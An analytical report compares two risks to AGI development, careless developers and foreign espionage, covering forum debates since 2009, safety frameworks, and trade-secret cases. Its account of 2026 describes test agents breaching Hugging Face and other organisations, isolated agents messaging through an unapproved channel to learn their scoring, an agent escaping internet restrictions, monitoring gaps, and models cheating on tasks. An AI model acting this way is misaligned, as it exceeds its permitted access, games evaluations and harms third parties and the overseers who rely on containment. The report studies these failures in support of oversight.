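# Unsafe Developers or Foreign Spies: Which Threat to AGI Development Is More Likely, and What It Means for Publishing Research

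## What are the two threats, and how did the question arise?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Several companies say they aim to build one, and governments increasingly treat the effort as a matter of national power. People who plan for AGI often weigh two dangers. A company or government might build it without adequate safeguards, or a foreign intelligence service might infiltrate a project that would otherwise have been safe and steal its work or sabotage it. Both dangers can be real at once, so it is useful to compare how much each adds to the risk of catastrophe. The answer affects practical decisions, above all which research to publish.

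Security specialists would describe each of these dangers with a threat model, which is an account of who might cause harm, what they want, what they can do and what obstacles they would face. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when it could evade correction. Adequate safeguards are alignment, testing, containment and oversight good enough that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Nobody has settled how good they must be, and a fair amount of the argument about unsafe developers is about this question.

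A thief could steal model weights or algorithmic secrets from an AI developer. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model immediately, without the developer. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make models more capable or cheaper to train. A thief would have to train a model to benefit from these methods, but could reuse them for later models.

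### The two chains of events

An unsafe developer can cause harm without anyone intending it, by building AGI that it fails to align. Even a law-abiding firm with decent intentions can do this. The developer may be a company that wants revenue or wants to build AGI before its competitors, or a government that wants a military or economic advantage. It has the staff, computing power and methods to succeed, but its safeguards fall short because it is in a hurry, its engineers made an error they didn't notice, or its leaders don't believe in the risk. If nobody inside or outside stops it, the system pursues something its developers didn't intend and does damage they can't reverse.

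This can also begin in many places. If ten developers are close to AGI, the care taken by nine doesn't protect anyone from the tenth unless the nine reach AGI early enough to do something about it.

Espionage needs a longer run of events. In the case that people usually have in mind, it goes like this:

1. A careful project exists, and it is ahead of anything the state could build by itself.
2. Officials of that state notice the project and believe that it will work.
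3. An intelligence service gets in, by breaking into the network or by recruiting or planting a member of staff.
4. The service takes something it can use, such as weights, algorithmic secrets or code.
5. The state finishes or runs the system without the safeguards, and does so before the careful project is done.

Sabotage differs from this path at step 4, where the service damages the project instead of copying it. The harm comes if somebody less careful then takes the lead. A state could also steal a perfectly obedient system and deliberately use it to do terrible things. Alignment doesn't help in that case, because the harm comes from the state's intentions.

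Because step 5 is an unsafe build, much of the espionage threat is the unsafe-developer threat, except that the developer starts from stolen work. How much danger the theft adds depends heavily on step 1. Stealing from a careful project turns a probably safe outcome into a probably unsafe one, while stealing from a careless project adds a second careless owner, which is bad but a much smaller change.

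### The question of November 2009

The two threats came up together in an early form on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. In November 2009, its members were collecting questions for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was a small nonprofit that hoped to build its own aligned AGI, which it called "Friendly AI".

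In the thread *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a user called MichaelGR summarised a warning he had first blogged in 2007. He thought that after a few more breakthroughs, governments and other powerful organisations would notice AGI. They could spy on the researchers, steal the code when it was almost ready, or ready but not yet certified as friendly, and launch their copy first without the necessary care and understanding. He asked what the institute was doing about this, whether other groups had thought about it, and, if the scenario was unrealistic, why.

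Most of those who answered thought it unrealistic, for reasons that don't all fit together.

Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, denied that powerful organisations would notice AGI merely because it was nearly finished, since he did not think past scientific breakthroughs had worked that way. He made an exception for uploading, the copying of a human brain into a computer, because it would probably still require a huge engineering project after the science was done, whereas he saw the science as the project in AGI. He later added that people seldom steal abstract ideas. Apple and Microsoft took ideas that Xerox wasn't using, he said, but more often nobody follows up a general idea at all.

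A member called alyssavance argued that spies would first have to believe that an AI could take over the world and that this small institute had a decent chance of building one where so many others had failed. She also rejected nuclear secrecy as a precedent because, she said, the chain reaction stayed secret only because one physicist, Leo Szilard, saw the danger. Johnicholas, another member, called the fear of idea theft "a crank trope" and thought it far more likely that the institute would be slower than the rest of the world. RobQ, who said he worked in cyber security, replied that Johnicholas had no idea how often foreign governments and ordinary criminals broke into American companies.

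MichaelGR replied that his critics couldn't consistently claim both that AGI matters more than anything else and that nobody will bother with it. If a machine smarter than any person would really be a greater source of power than any other, he argued, it would be odd for all the powerful organisations to miss this, especially once researchers had published a few of the breakthroughs.

This inference is weaker than it looks, because something can be enormously important and go unrecognised for decades. alyssavance gave examples in reply. Stalin missed the coming German invasion despite warnings from his subordinates, and two private citizens, Warren Buffett and Ted Turner, had to start an organisation to deal with poorly guarded Russian nuclear weapons. Jess_Riedel answered that he could think of a dozen cases where powerful organisations did notice important things, so hers were close to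 worthless as evidence of what usually happens. He was right, but his own dozen would have been no better, since neither of them had counted how often such organisations notice important things and how often they miss them. Espionage also doesn't require governments in general to be alert, since one capable state is enough.

MichaelGR has since turned out to be right about this part of the argument. AGI development became the kind of enormous engineering project that Vassar had made an exception for, with data centres too large to overlook, and governments noticed. Vassar's remark about abstract ideas also applies less well now, because model weights are a file rather than an idea, and a copy works as well as the original. Algorithmic secrets are closer to what he had in mind.

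Two other replies hold up much better today. Timtyler questioned step 1, asking why anyone should assume that the institute would get anywhere before other organisations did. Nick_Tarleton pointed out that the officials must understand AGI well enough to want to steal it, but not well enough to see why care is necessary. If they have "that exact wrong level of cluefulness", he asked, why wouldn't they already have their own AGI project, much better funded and much less careful? On this view, spying adds little to the risk, because a state interested enough to steal AGI would already be an unsafe developer.

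MichaelGR partly answered Tarleton's objection in a reply to timtyler. He suggested that some researchers might understand the breakthroughs but know they were too far behind to catch up. Their best way of getting there first would be to persuade an intelligence agency to steal the code. So a state can both run its own project and steal, and the project makes the theft more useful because it supplies people who can use the stolen code. This changes the question from whether a thief would exist to how much time the theft would save.

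In the same reply, MichaelGR conceded the point about likelihood, writing that he "never said it was the most probable thing that can go wrong". He claimed that the scenario deserved serious attention because it would be catastrophic if it happened. That is a good reason to buy some security, but a weak one for letting the espionage threat decide what researchers publish, since doing so does harm if unsafe developers are the larger threat. Johnicholas made a similar point when he asked people to weigh the danger of theft against the danger that insularity would slow innovation.

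Yudkowsky recorded answers to 30 of the thread's questions in January 2010, but not to the one about spies. He came close to it when he explained why the institute wanted a precise theory of AI. If the necessary understanding became widespread, he said, someone would use it to throw together a much simpler AI, built to lower standards, that would destroy the world. The group holding the understanding therefore had to be "small enough that there is not one defector". He feared that the knowledge would reach a careless builder, and a foreign agent would have been only one way for it to leak. He was also asked which kinds of organisation might build an unfriendly AGI. He ranked commercial projects such as start-ups and hedge funds first, academic research second and the military third, but was reluctant to give numbers.

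A commenter on the forum later pointed out that the institute had reported losing $118,803 to theft in 2009, and argued that code isn't much harder to steal than money in a bank account.

### Secrecy as a remedy: 2011 and 2013

Secrecy looks like the obvious response to the threat of theft or interference. LessWrong members argued about it in 2011 under a post called *Self-improving AGI*. The post's author, a German with a background in psychology, was thinking more about hostile publics and rival powers than about spies. He expected most people to reject AGI once they took it seriously, and some countries to react badly to an AGI built in America. He thought that talking openly did no harm for the time being and brought in recruits and money. But he thought that in a decade or so researchers might do better to keep a low profile, work in a semi-covert international project modeled on CERN,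 the European physics laboratory, and present the system as roughly human-level without mentioning that it could improve itself.

One commenter raised two problems with secret projects that he thought people kept ignoring. First, more errors survive when fewer people read the code, which is why cryptographers assume that a system with an unpublished design is insecure. Second, if a secret team learns that a certain line of research leads to a system that only seems friendly, it won't warn other teams on the same path. He imagined three secret teams, each with an insight that would by itself produce an AGI that was only superficially nice, where the three insights combined would have had a much better chance of producing a tolerable one. He also thought that a project that lied about its aims would struggle to win anyone's trust afterwards. The German author accepted both problems and added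 that if the truth leaked, the public backlash would be fatal.

Another participant answered that open code poses a worse danger, because people who don't know what they are doing can copy an AGI project and continue it in their own way. He thought the comparison with cryptography failed here, because well-tested ciphers had flawed predecessors that people ran, broke and repaired, whereas a flawed AGI might not leave anyone the chance to repair it. Someone else replied that careless copies of open software rarely succeed because they lack marketing, support and contacts. That is true of software that needs users, but a dangerous system might need to run only once, so the cost of the computers is probably a better obstacle.

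According to the most useful comment in the thread, secrecy helps a project that is already right about everything and has all the money it needs, because it prevents interference. Otherwise, secrecy keeps away outsiders who would have found the project's mistakes, paid for its work or given it ideas. Hardly any project could honestly claim to meet both conditions, least of all on alignment.

In 2013 two members of the forum discussed the narrower question of whether secrecy would work. One argued that a team has to get most of the way to AGI before it can start on many of the problems specific to making it friendly, and that those problems would then take a long time compared with the remaining capability work. If so, every careful project goes through a period when it has a nearly complete AGI and unfinished safeguards. Theft would be most harmful during this period, which is the one MichaelGR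 had described.

This member asked what would stop someone from stealing or leaking MIRI's unpublished results in the meantime. The other admitted that this was a big worry and suggested the kind of security that had "mostly worked" for the Manhattan Project and for secret programmes at the National Security Agency. (The Manhattan Project is an awkward model, since Soviet agents infiltrated it.) He also mentioned a team so discreet that a single donor could fund it. The sceptic objected that information security favours the attacker, so a defender has to spend far more. He wrote that hiding might work better, but a hidden team would struggle to attract talent and grow, and a small team has fewer people looking for errors, which makes an accidental disaster more likely.

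I think that last objection ties the two threats together most closely. In the terms of the 2011 thread, the measures that keep spies out also remove the critics who might have caught a fatal mistake.

### Why this bears on publication

An open publication informs careless developers and spies alike, and it also spreads what its authors have learned about safety. The balance between these effects depends on the kind of research. Capability research, which makes AI systems more able, helps a careless developer reach AGI sooner. A published alignment method may be the only one such a developer ever uses, and it is just as useful to a state running a stolen model. But the two kinds of research overlap. In the 2013 exchange, the member who trusted in security said that researchers could start on some problems specific to friendliness immediately. The sceptic replied that MIRI was instead working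 on subjects such as decision theory and logical uncertainty, which he thought were relevant to friendliness but would also bring AGI closer.

Withholding a result also works differently against the two threats. A careless company that relies on the open literature won't get an unpublished result until it makes the discovery itself, but an intelligence service can steal it. Someone who mostly fears spies therefore needs to secure the work first, because withholding unsecured work mainly keeps it from honest readers, including those who would have corrected it. Someone who mostly fears careless developers has a reason to withhold capability research and an equally strong reason to share alignment research. In 2018, MIRI chose to keep most of its new research private by default.

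## How likely is it that AGI is built without adequate safeguards?

The likelihood depends on how strictly "adequate" is defined. No company has met the strictest standard discussed here, while the loosest standards are policies that companies write for themselves and can change.

### Six requirements for a safe project

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) names six requirements for a good AGI project and grades performance on each. The lowest grade is "token", and a project needs at least "adequate" on all six. Yudkowsky wrote the list in November 2017, after an AI researcher asked him what qualities a good AGI project should have, and MIRI published it in May 2022 with only light editing.

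| Requirement | Token | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody in control opposes the very idea of aligning AGI | Every leader and board member understands how hard and dangerous alignment is |
| Closure (keeping research secret) | Staff can avoid publishing at some personal cost | Everyone agrees to secrecy, and people see only what they need |
| Operational security | Strangers can't wander through the building | Major governments can't quietly steal the work without unusual effort |
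| Commitment to the common good | Leaders say vague things about sharing the benefits | Leaders commit to what humanity would want on reflection, and put not destroying it first |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely grasp that an AI won't automatically obey | The project treats AGI as mostly an alignment problem, and someone able to invent deep new safety measures leads the technical work |
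| Resources | The project can attract donors and good researchers | The project is two years ahead of everyone else |

Closure and operational security are about leaks. The other four requirements concern the developer itself, so a project could keep out every spy and still fail. Yudkowsky called alignment mindset "the real killer". He argued that people with ordinary caution can't recognise deeper caution in others, so they don't know whom to hire or what they are missing. He therefore expected any new project started by a rich person, a company or a government to lack this mindset unless something extraordinary happened. On this view, careless development is the default, and theft is one way a rare careful project could fail.

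He set such strict requirements because he expected a dangerous interval like the one LessWrong members had discussed in 2013, and thought it would last at least a year. In his version, the project can't yet align its AGI well enough for even the limited task of stopping anyone else from destroying the world with AGI. During that time, anybody with the code could remove the safety measures, run the system at full power and cause a catastrophe. The project therefore needs a lead to give it time for safety work, and secrecy to keep the code from anyone who would run it unsafely. Someone who doesn't expect such an interval has much less reason to insist on a two-year lead or military-style secrecy, though the project would still need people who understand alignment.

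MIRI wrote in 2017 that it did not believe any project met all of its conditions, though it saw ways one could. Outsiders can check a company's lead more easily than its engineers' mindset. In November 2026 the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad capability index and was three points behind on another. With the two companies that close, neither has the required two-year lead. So no developer at the frontier meets all six requirements today, whatever the quality of its safety work.

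The standard has a serious weakness. Yudkowsky wrote that a project could essentially only get the right mindset by trusting him or his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as a possible exception. If only two or three people can recognise an adequate project, nobody else can check their verdict. A company that fails could reasonably reply that it was tested on whether it agrees with Yudkowsky about alignment.

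### The standards that developers write for themselves

Developers have a more practical instrument, the safety framework, which is a published policy for handling dangerous capabilities. The company names the capabilities that worry it, such as skill at cyberattacks or AI research, tests its models for them, and promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a threshold. Companies sometimes hold back a model because of such capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model to only a handful of trusted organisations because it could expose security weaknesses to criminals, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

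Yudkowsky's six requirements apply to an organisation before it builds anything dangerous, whereas frameworks apply mainly to a model, and much of the testing comes after training. A company can satisfy its own framework without having a lead over its competitors or a board whose members all take the danger seriously. But unlike the six requirements, a framework can let anyone tell whether the company kept its promise, provided the threshold is a number and an outsider runs the test.

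In practice the frameworks often lack these features. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded nine companies on their safety practices in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The index found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release against executives' wishes. xAI has no procedure that links crossing a threshold to a decision about release. The reviewers also urged Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish full frameworks.

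The most important safety promise for AGI was to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy is instead built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

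A reasonable argument for the change is that if only the careful developers stop, the careless ones take the lead, and the first AGI may be worse. But the leading models are now about equal, so a pledge that applies only to a company with a significant lead currently has no effect. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since said that they would support a joint slowdown or pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that each would stop only if well-funded rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms, and that none has offered to go first.

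### What went wrong in 2026

The gaps in these policies would matter less if safeguards worked well in practice, but several failed during 2026, mostly while companies were testing or training unreleased models.

The largest failure began when OpenAI tested how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. An agent is a model that acts on a computer with little supervision. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from this test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

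The isolation failed first, and then the monitoring did. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported in October that METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, had since found further gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched them, but the reviewers had not rechecked them when the article was published.

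On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations. According to Anadolu Agency, the breaches dated back to April and happened during safety evaluations that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. The company disclosed a fourth breach in September. Models from Meta and Google also caused breaches during tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of such admissions after July, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website.

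In November California sued OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the July attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. No court has tested these claims yet, but even a much smaller number of incidents would suggest that the attack wasn't an isolated event.

These incidents involved failures in the same measures that developers would rely on with a more capable system: isolating it, monitoring it and setting up its tests correctly. None of the agents was an AGI, and none of the incidents was a catastrophe, but they occurred at companies with some of the best safety records in the industry.

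In the July index, existential safety received the worst grades of the six categories. This category covers a company's strategy for preventing catastrophe, its internal monitoring and control, its own technical safety research and its support for outside research. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. In the previous edition, eight companies also received only Ds and Fs, according to Fortune (2025).

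Seven academics and policy experts gave these grades, each using their own weights, and the institute averaged them. A D+ is therefore an expert judgement about effort and planning, and can't be converted into a probability of disaster. The institute also isn't neutral. Its separate category for information sharing gives companies credit for answering its own survey and for endorsing a 2025 public statement on superintelligence. Mistral, which came last overall, told reporters that the method doesn't suit companies that let users download their models. The evidence ends on 3 June, so the grades reflect neither the July attack nor the efforts that followed it. Still, a biased scale would more easily explain a gap between companies than the low marks in this category for the three leaders, whose overall grades were C or better.

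Results from a December test were less uniform. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports independent measurements of how often models cheat on the tasks they are given. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's models, but over 50% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model that rarely cheats on a test could still do something terrible, so the low rates are only mildly reassuring. The differences between companies are more informative, because they suggest that much of this misbehaviour is avoidable with current methods and that some developers release models without avoiding it.

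### Signs of restraint, and what became of them

Developers also gave up time and revenue for safety in 2026, so they probably care about it at least somewhat.

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI went further in September after more incidents. In one, an agent in training got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and suspended all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model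 didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

By 19 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months after the report about its predecessor. Its engineers may have fixed the problem. The low cheating rate is consistent with that, but nobody outside OpenAI has comparable figures for the shelved model, and cheating on a task is a different fault from exceeding one's authority. The episode is good evidence that a company will hold back a product that fails the company's own tests, but weaker evidence that it will wait for long, since a strong competitor was selling a rival model throughout.

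Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as "low". If the rating is right, a leading developer can still build a very capable model that mostly does what its makers want. But the rating is Anthropic's judgement of its own product, and it covers only one model. By mid-November Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz recommended for the hardest and most complex tasks. A low rating for one generation gives limited assurance about the next, especially if developers use each model to help build its successor.

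Anthropic has also delayed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. The delay is therefore meant to reduce both dangers that this report compares, unsafe development and theft by foreign spies. The article also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that a security incident had caused the delay. Dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others are to follow.

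Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days after it finishes training an advanced model before using that model in research on future ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The gap probably reflects how long a company thinks it can wait while its competitors don't wait at all. All of these delays are much shorter than the year or more that Yudkowsky thought a careful project would need. If he is right, no company has yet shown that it would accept anything close to the necessary delay. But the delays of 2026 are about the right length if alignment needs only a few extra weeks for each model.

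The other important promise was to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with access like that of employees. Amodei committed Anthropic to this on 12 September, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

OpenAI named four groups on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They will look at different problems:

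- Apollo Research will investigate whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would catch them.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI carries out late in training.
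- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish what it finds.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to spend four months inside OpenAI. They will study whether training rewards a model for undermining human control, whether the model does so in tests or in everyday use within the company, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This matters because readers of an evaluator's report otherwise can't know what the company withheld.

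However, the scheme falls short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of groups and the questions they will ask, but points out that they won't have the same access as employees. OpenAI decides what to show them based on what each evaluation needs. He also notes that OpenAI presented the scheme as fulfilling a separate agreement with the White House and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. This suggests to him that the company is retreating from that pledge, though he hopes the pilot will lead to full access.

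Outside evaluators partly address the 2011 worry about secret projects, because they can look for errors in a company's work while its methods stay hidden from the public. But they can't make the company act on what they find, and Amodei's proposal that the law should allow someone to block dangerous training hasn't been adopted.

### Governments as builders and gatekeepers

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that any state runs its own AGI project. A secret project is possible, but it would need many advanced chips and very large data centres, which are difficult to hide. A government that wanted AGI quickly would more likely take over or direct a company that already had the staff and equipment. The risk from a careless state is therefore not negligible and could grow suddenly, but for now a company is more likely than a state to build AGI carelessly.

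Governments are mostly customers and regulators of AI companies. The Future of Life Institute found that between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually abandoned their bans on military uses, and that xAI and Mistral also sought defence work. A government that relies on these companies for weapons and intelligence has a reason to keep their models advancing, so it may regulate them less strictly.

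The United States has nonetheless shown that it can stop a release. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public launch, and the government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. The government also asked OpenAI to limit an early version of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed the model's capabilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

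Officials worried about what outsiders, especially foreigners, might do with the models' hacking skills. Their intervention would have done little to prevent that summer's failures, because the July attack came from an internal test. An unaligned AGI could likewise do damage before anyone applied to release it. A government that wants to prevent this has to look at training and internal use, as Amodei now proposes.

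The White House Accord on Super Intelligence provides only partial safeguards. President Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has had some effect, because OpenAI cites it as a reason for admitting its four groups of assessors. But it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral haven't signed it. InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to put the public at risk.

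Trump said he would choose someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". The appointment makes one official responsible for the subject, but it doesn't by itself turn the companies' promises into law, and it doesn't amount to a government project to build AGI. Trump has also argued that rules should be lighter because China might catch up, and has warned that strict rules could slow American progress.

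Yudkowsky doubted that a project could get the best protection against spies, which only a state can provide, and still keep leaders who were trustworthy and committed to the common good. If he was right, the strongest defence against espionage would make careless or malicious development more likely. His doubt rests on a low opinion of governments rather than on any example of a state running an AGI project, but anyone who proposes to nationalise AGI for security needs an answer to it.

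### Would catastrophe follow?

Almost all of this evidence concerns whether safeguards meet some stated standard, not whether a catastrophe follows when they don't. Suppose, for illustration, that two people both see a 95% chance that the first AGI falls short of Yudkowsky's requirements. One thinks such an AGI would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other thinks 80%. The first would put the total risk from this source at about 5%, and the second at 76%. They could agree about every incident of 2026 and still give these different estimates, because they disagree about how difficult alignment is.

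Amodei argues that the risk is manageable. He thinks that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer holds it back when something looks wrong. He also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. He thinks the risks can become very small with the right choices, and he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

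He adds that other companies would make the right choices too, because of what he calls the "Race to the Top". When a company adopts a good practice, it attracts recruits who care about that practice, and its competitors copy it so as not to lose them. Customers and journalists sometimes apply the same pressure. The evaluator pledges are a fair test of this idea. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment, with no law requiring it, but then delivered a weaker version. So companies do copy good practices from competitors, but they may do so only as far as they find convenient.

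The events of 2026 can also support the optimists. Agents misbehaved, people found out, and the companies paused, patched their systems and let in outsiders. Engineers have made many dangerous technologies safer by learning from failures of this size. Mowshowitz grants in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

Mowshowitz doesn't think this will last. He objects that Amodei asserts without argument that skilled operation and moderate caution will be enough, and he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate for what the company is trying to build. Anthropic also has to stay near the front if it wants other companies to imitate it, which encourages everyone to go faster. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz says there is no reason to think anyone could align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and no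 good plan for what to do with an aligned one. Some politicians share the conclusion, including Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

Yudkowsky gave the technical reason for this pessimism in an exchange beneath his 2022 post. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, suggested that it might be easier to give an AI the goal of working out what people want than to give it a small task with no harmful side effects. She argued that what an agent wants might have a short mathematical description, whereas "harmful side effects" covers a vast number of different things. Yudkowsky answered that developers can only gather evidence about human preferences while a system is weak enough to be safe, but must rely on that evidence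 when the system is far more intelligent and faces choices that never came up in training. He added that they can't correct the system by asking people to rate the results, because it could deceive the raters.

This is a problem for Amodei's argument, since the good results come from today's models, which are on the safe side of that divide. He can reply that developers won't depend on ratings alone if they can examine a model's internal workings. The index's reviewers were sceptical of relying on this, remarking that "detection is not prevention". A developer that finds a dangerous goal in its model still has to know how to remove it, or be willing to give the model up. Yudkowsky's critics can reply that he assumes a large and sudden change in a model's behaviour. If capabilities grow gradually, developers may see the new failures in milder forms first, as they did in 2026. Nobody has yet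 tried to control a system much more capable than its overseers, so the evidence doesn't show which side is right.

The evidence supports a high probability that AGI will arrive with safeguards that many experts consider inadequate, if one of today's developers builds it within the next few years. A long lead for a careful company or a law that could stop dangerous training would lower that probability, but neither exists now. A spy who stole from any current project would therefore be stealing from a developer that already falls short of the strictest standard. The theft could still do considerable harm, because a company that delays training to improve alignment is safer than one with no safety plan.

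## What have foreign states and rival firms taken from AI developers?

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that a foreign state has stolen the weights of a leading AI model. However, an engineer took designs for Google's AI supercomputers, and US officials accuse six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models by collecting the models' answers in bulk. US officials also suspect that Chinese intelligence targeted the head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

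| Case | Loss | Who is responsible | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, 2022–2023 | Secrets about the hardware and software for training large models | A Google employee with a start-up in China | Strong for theft, weak for a link to the Chinese state |
| Distillation campaigns, since late 2024 | Model outputs | Chinese AI companies | Detailed accusations, but little published data; very thin on the government's role |
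| Nvidia, 2025–2026 | Possibly chips | Possibly a state intelligence service | Unnamed sources and an unfinished investigation |

### The engineer who copied Google's designs

Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on its supercomputing data centres. In spring 2022 he began copying text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop. He turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. He did this for about a year. His job gave him access to the documents, so he didn't need to hack anything.

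In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the theft of more than 2,000 pages about the systems Google uses to train and run large models. The pages covered Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Courthouse News gives the government's total as 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, so the smaller figure may include only the pages that contained trade secrets.

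Ding's files were closest to algorithmic secrets and didn't include a trained model. They were useful only to a company that could also get the chips and pay for a data centre. Ding told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In a November 2023 document, his company claimed experience with Google's platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to the indictment quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

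The evidence of state involvement was much weaker. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China, so he would seem to be at the office. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he wanted to help China reach the international level in computing power. The Justice Department said the trial evidence also showed that he intended to benefit two Chinese government-controlled entities by helping with an AI supercomputer and chip research.

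On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions but left the seven theft convictions in place. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

The case depended on timing, because Ding finished uploading the files in spring 2023 and the evidence of his interest in working with state bodies came from that autumn. Prosecutors argued that he had planned such work from the start, and that he was continuing the same crime when he downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023. Chhabria answered that they hadn't presented the download to the jury as a theft. In the order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he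 also found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. By late 2023, he wrote, Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

Neither the verdict nor the acquittal settles whether a foreign state was involved in the theft. Chhabria had ruled earlier, as Courthouse News reported, that the economic espionage law doesn't require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, so the original verdict didn't mean that the jury had found an intelligence operation. The acquittal means that prosecutors failed to prove what Ding intended during certain months. It doesn't rule out that some official knew about the theft or hoped to gain from it. The case is good evidence that an insider can take valuable secrets, but not that states send such insiders.

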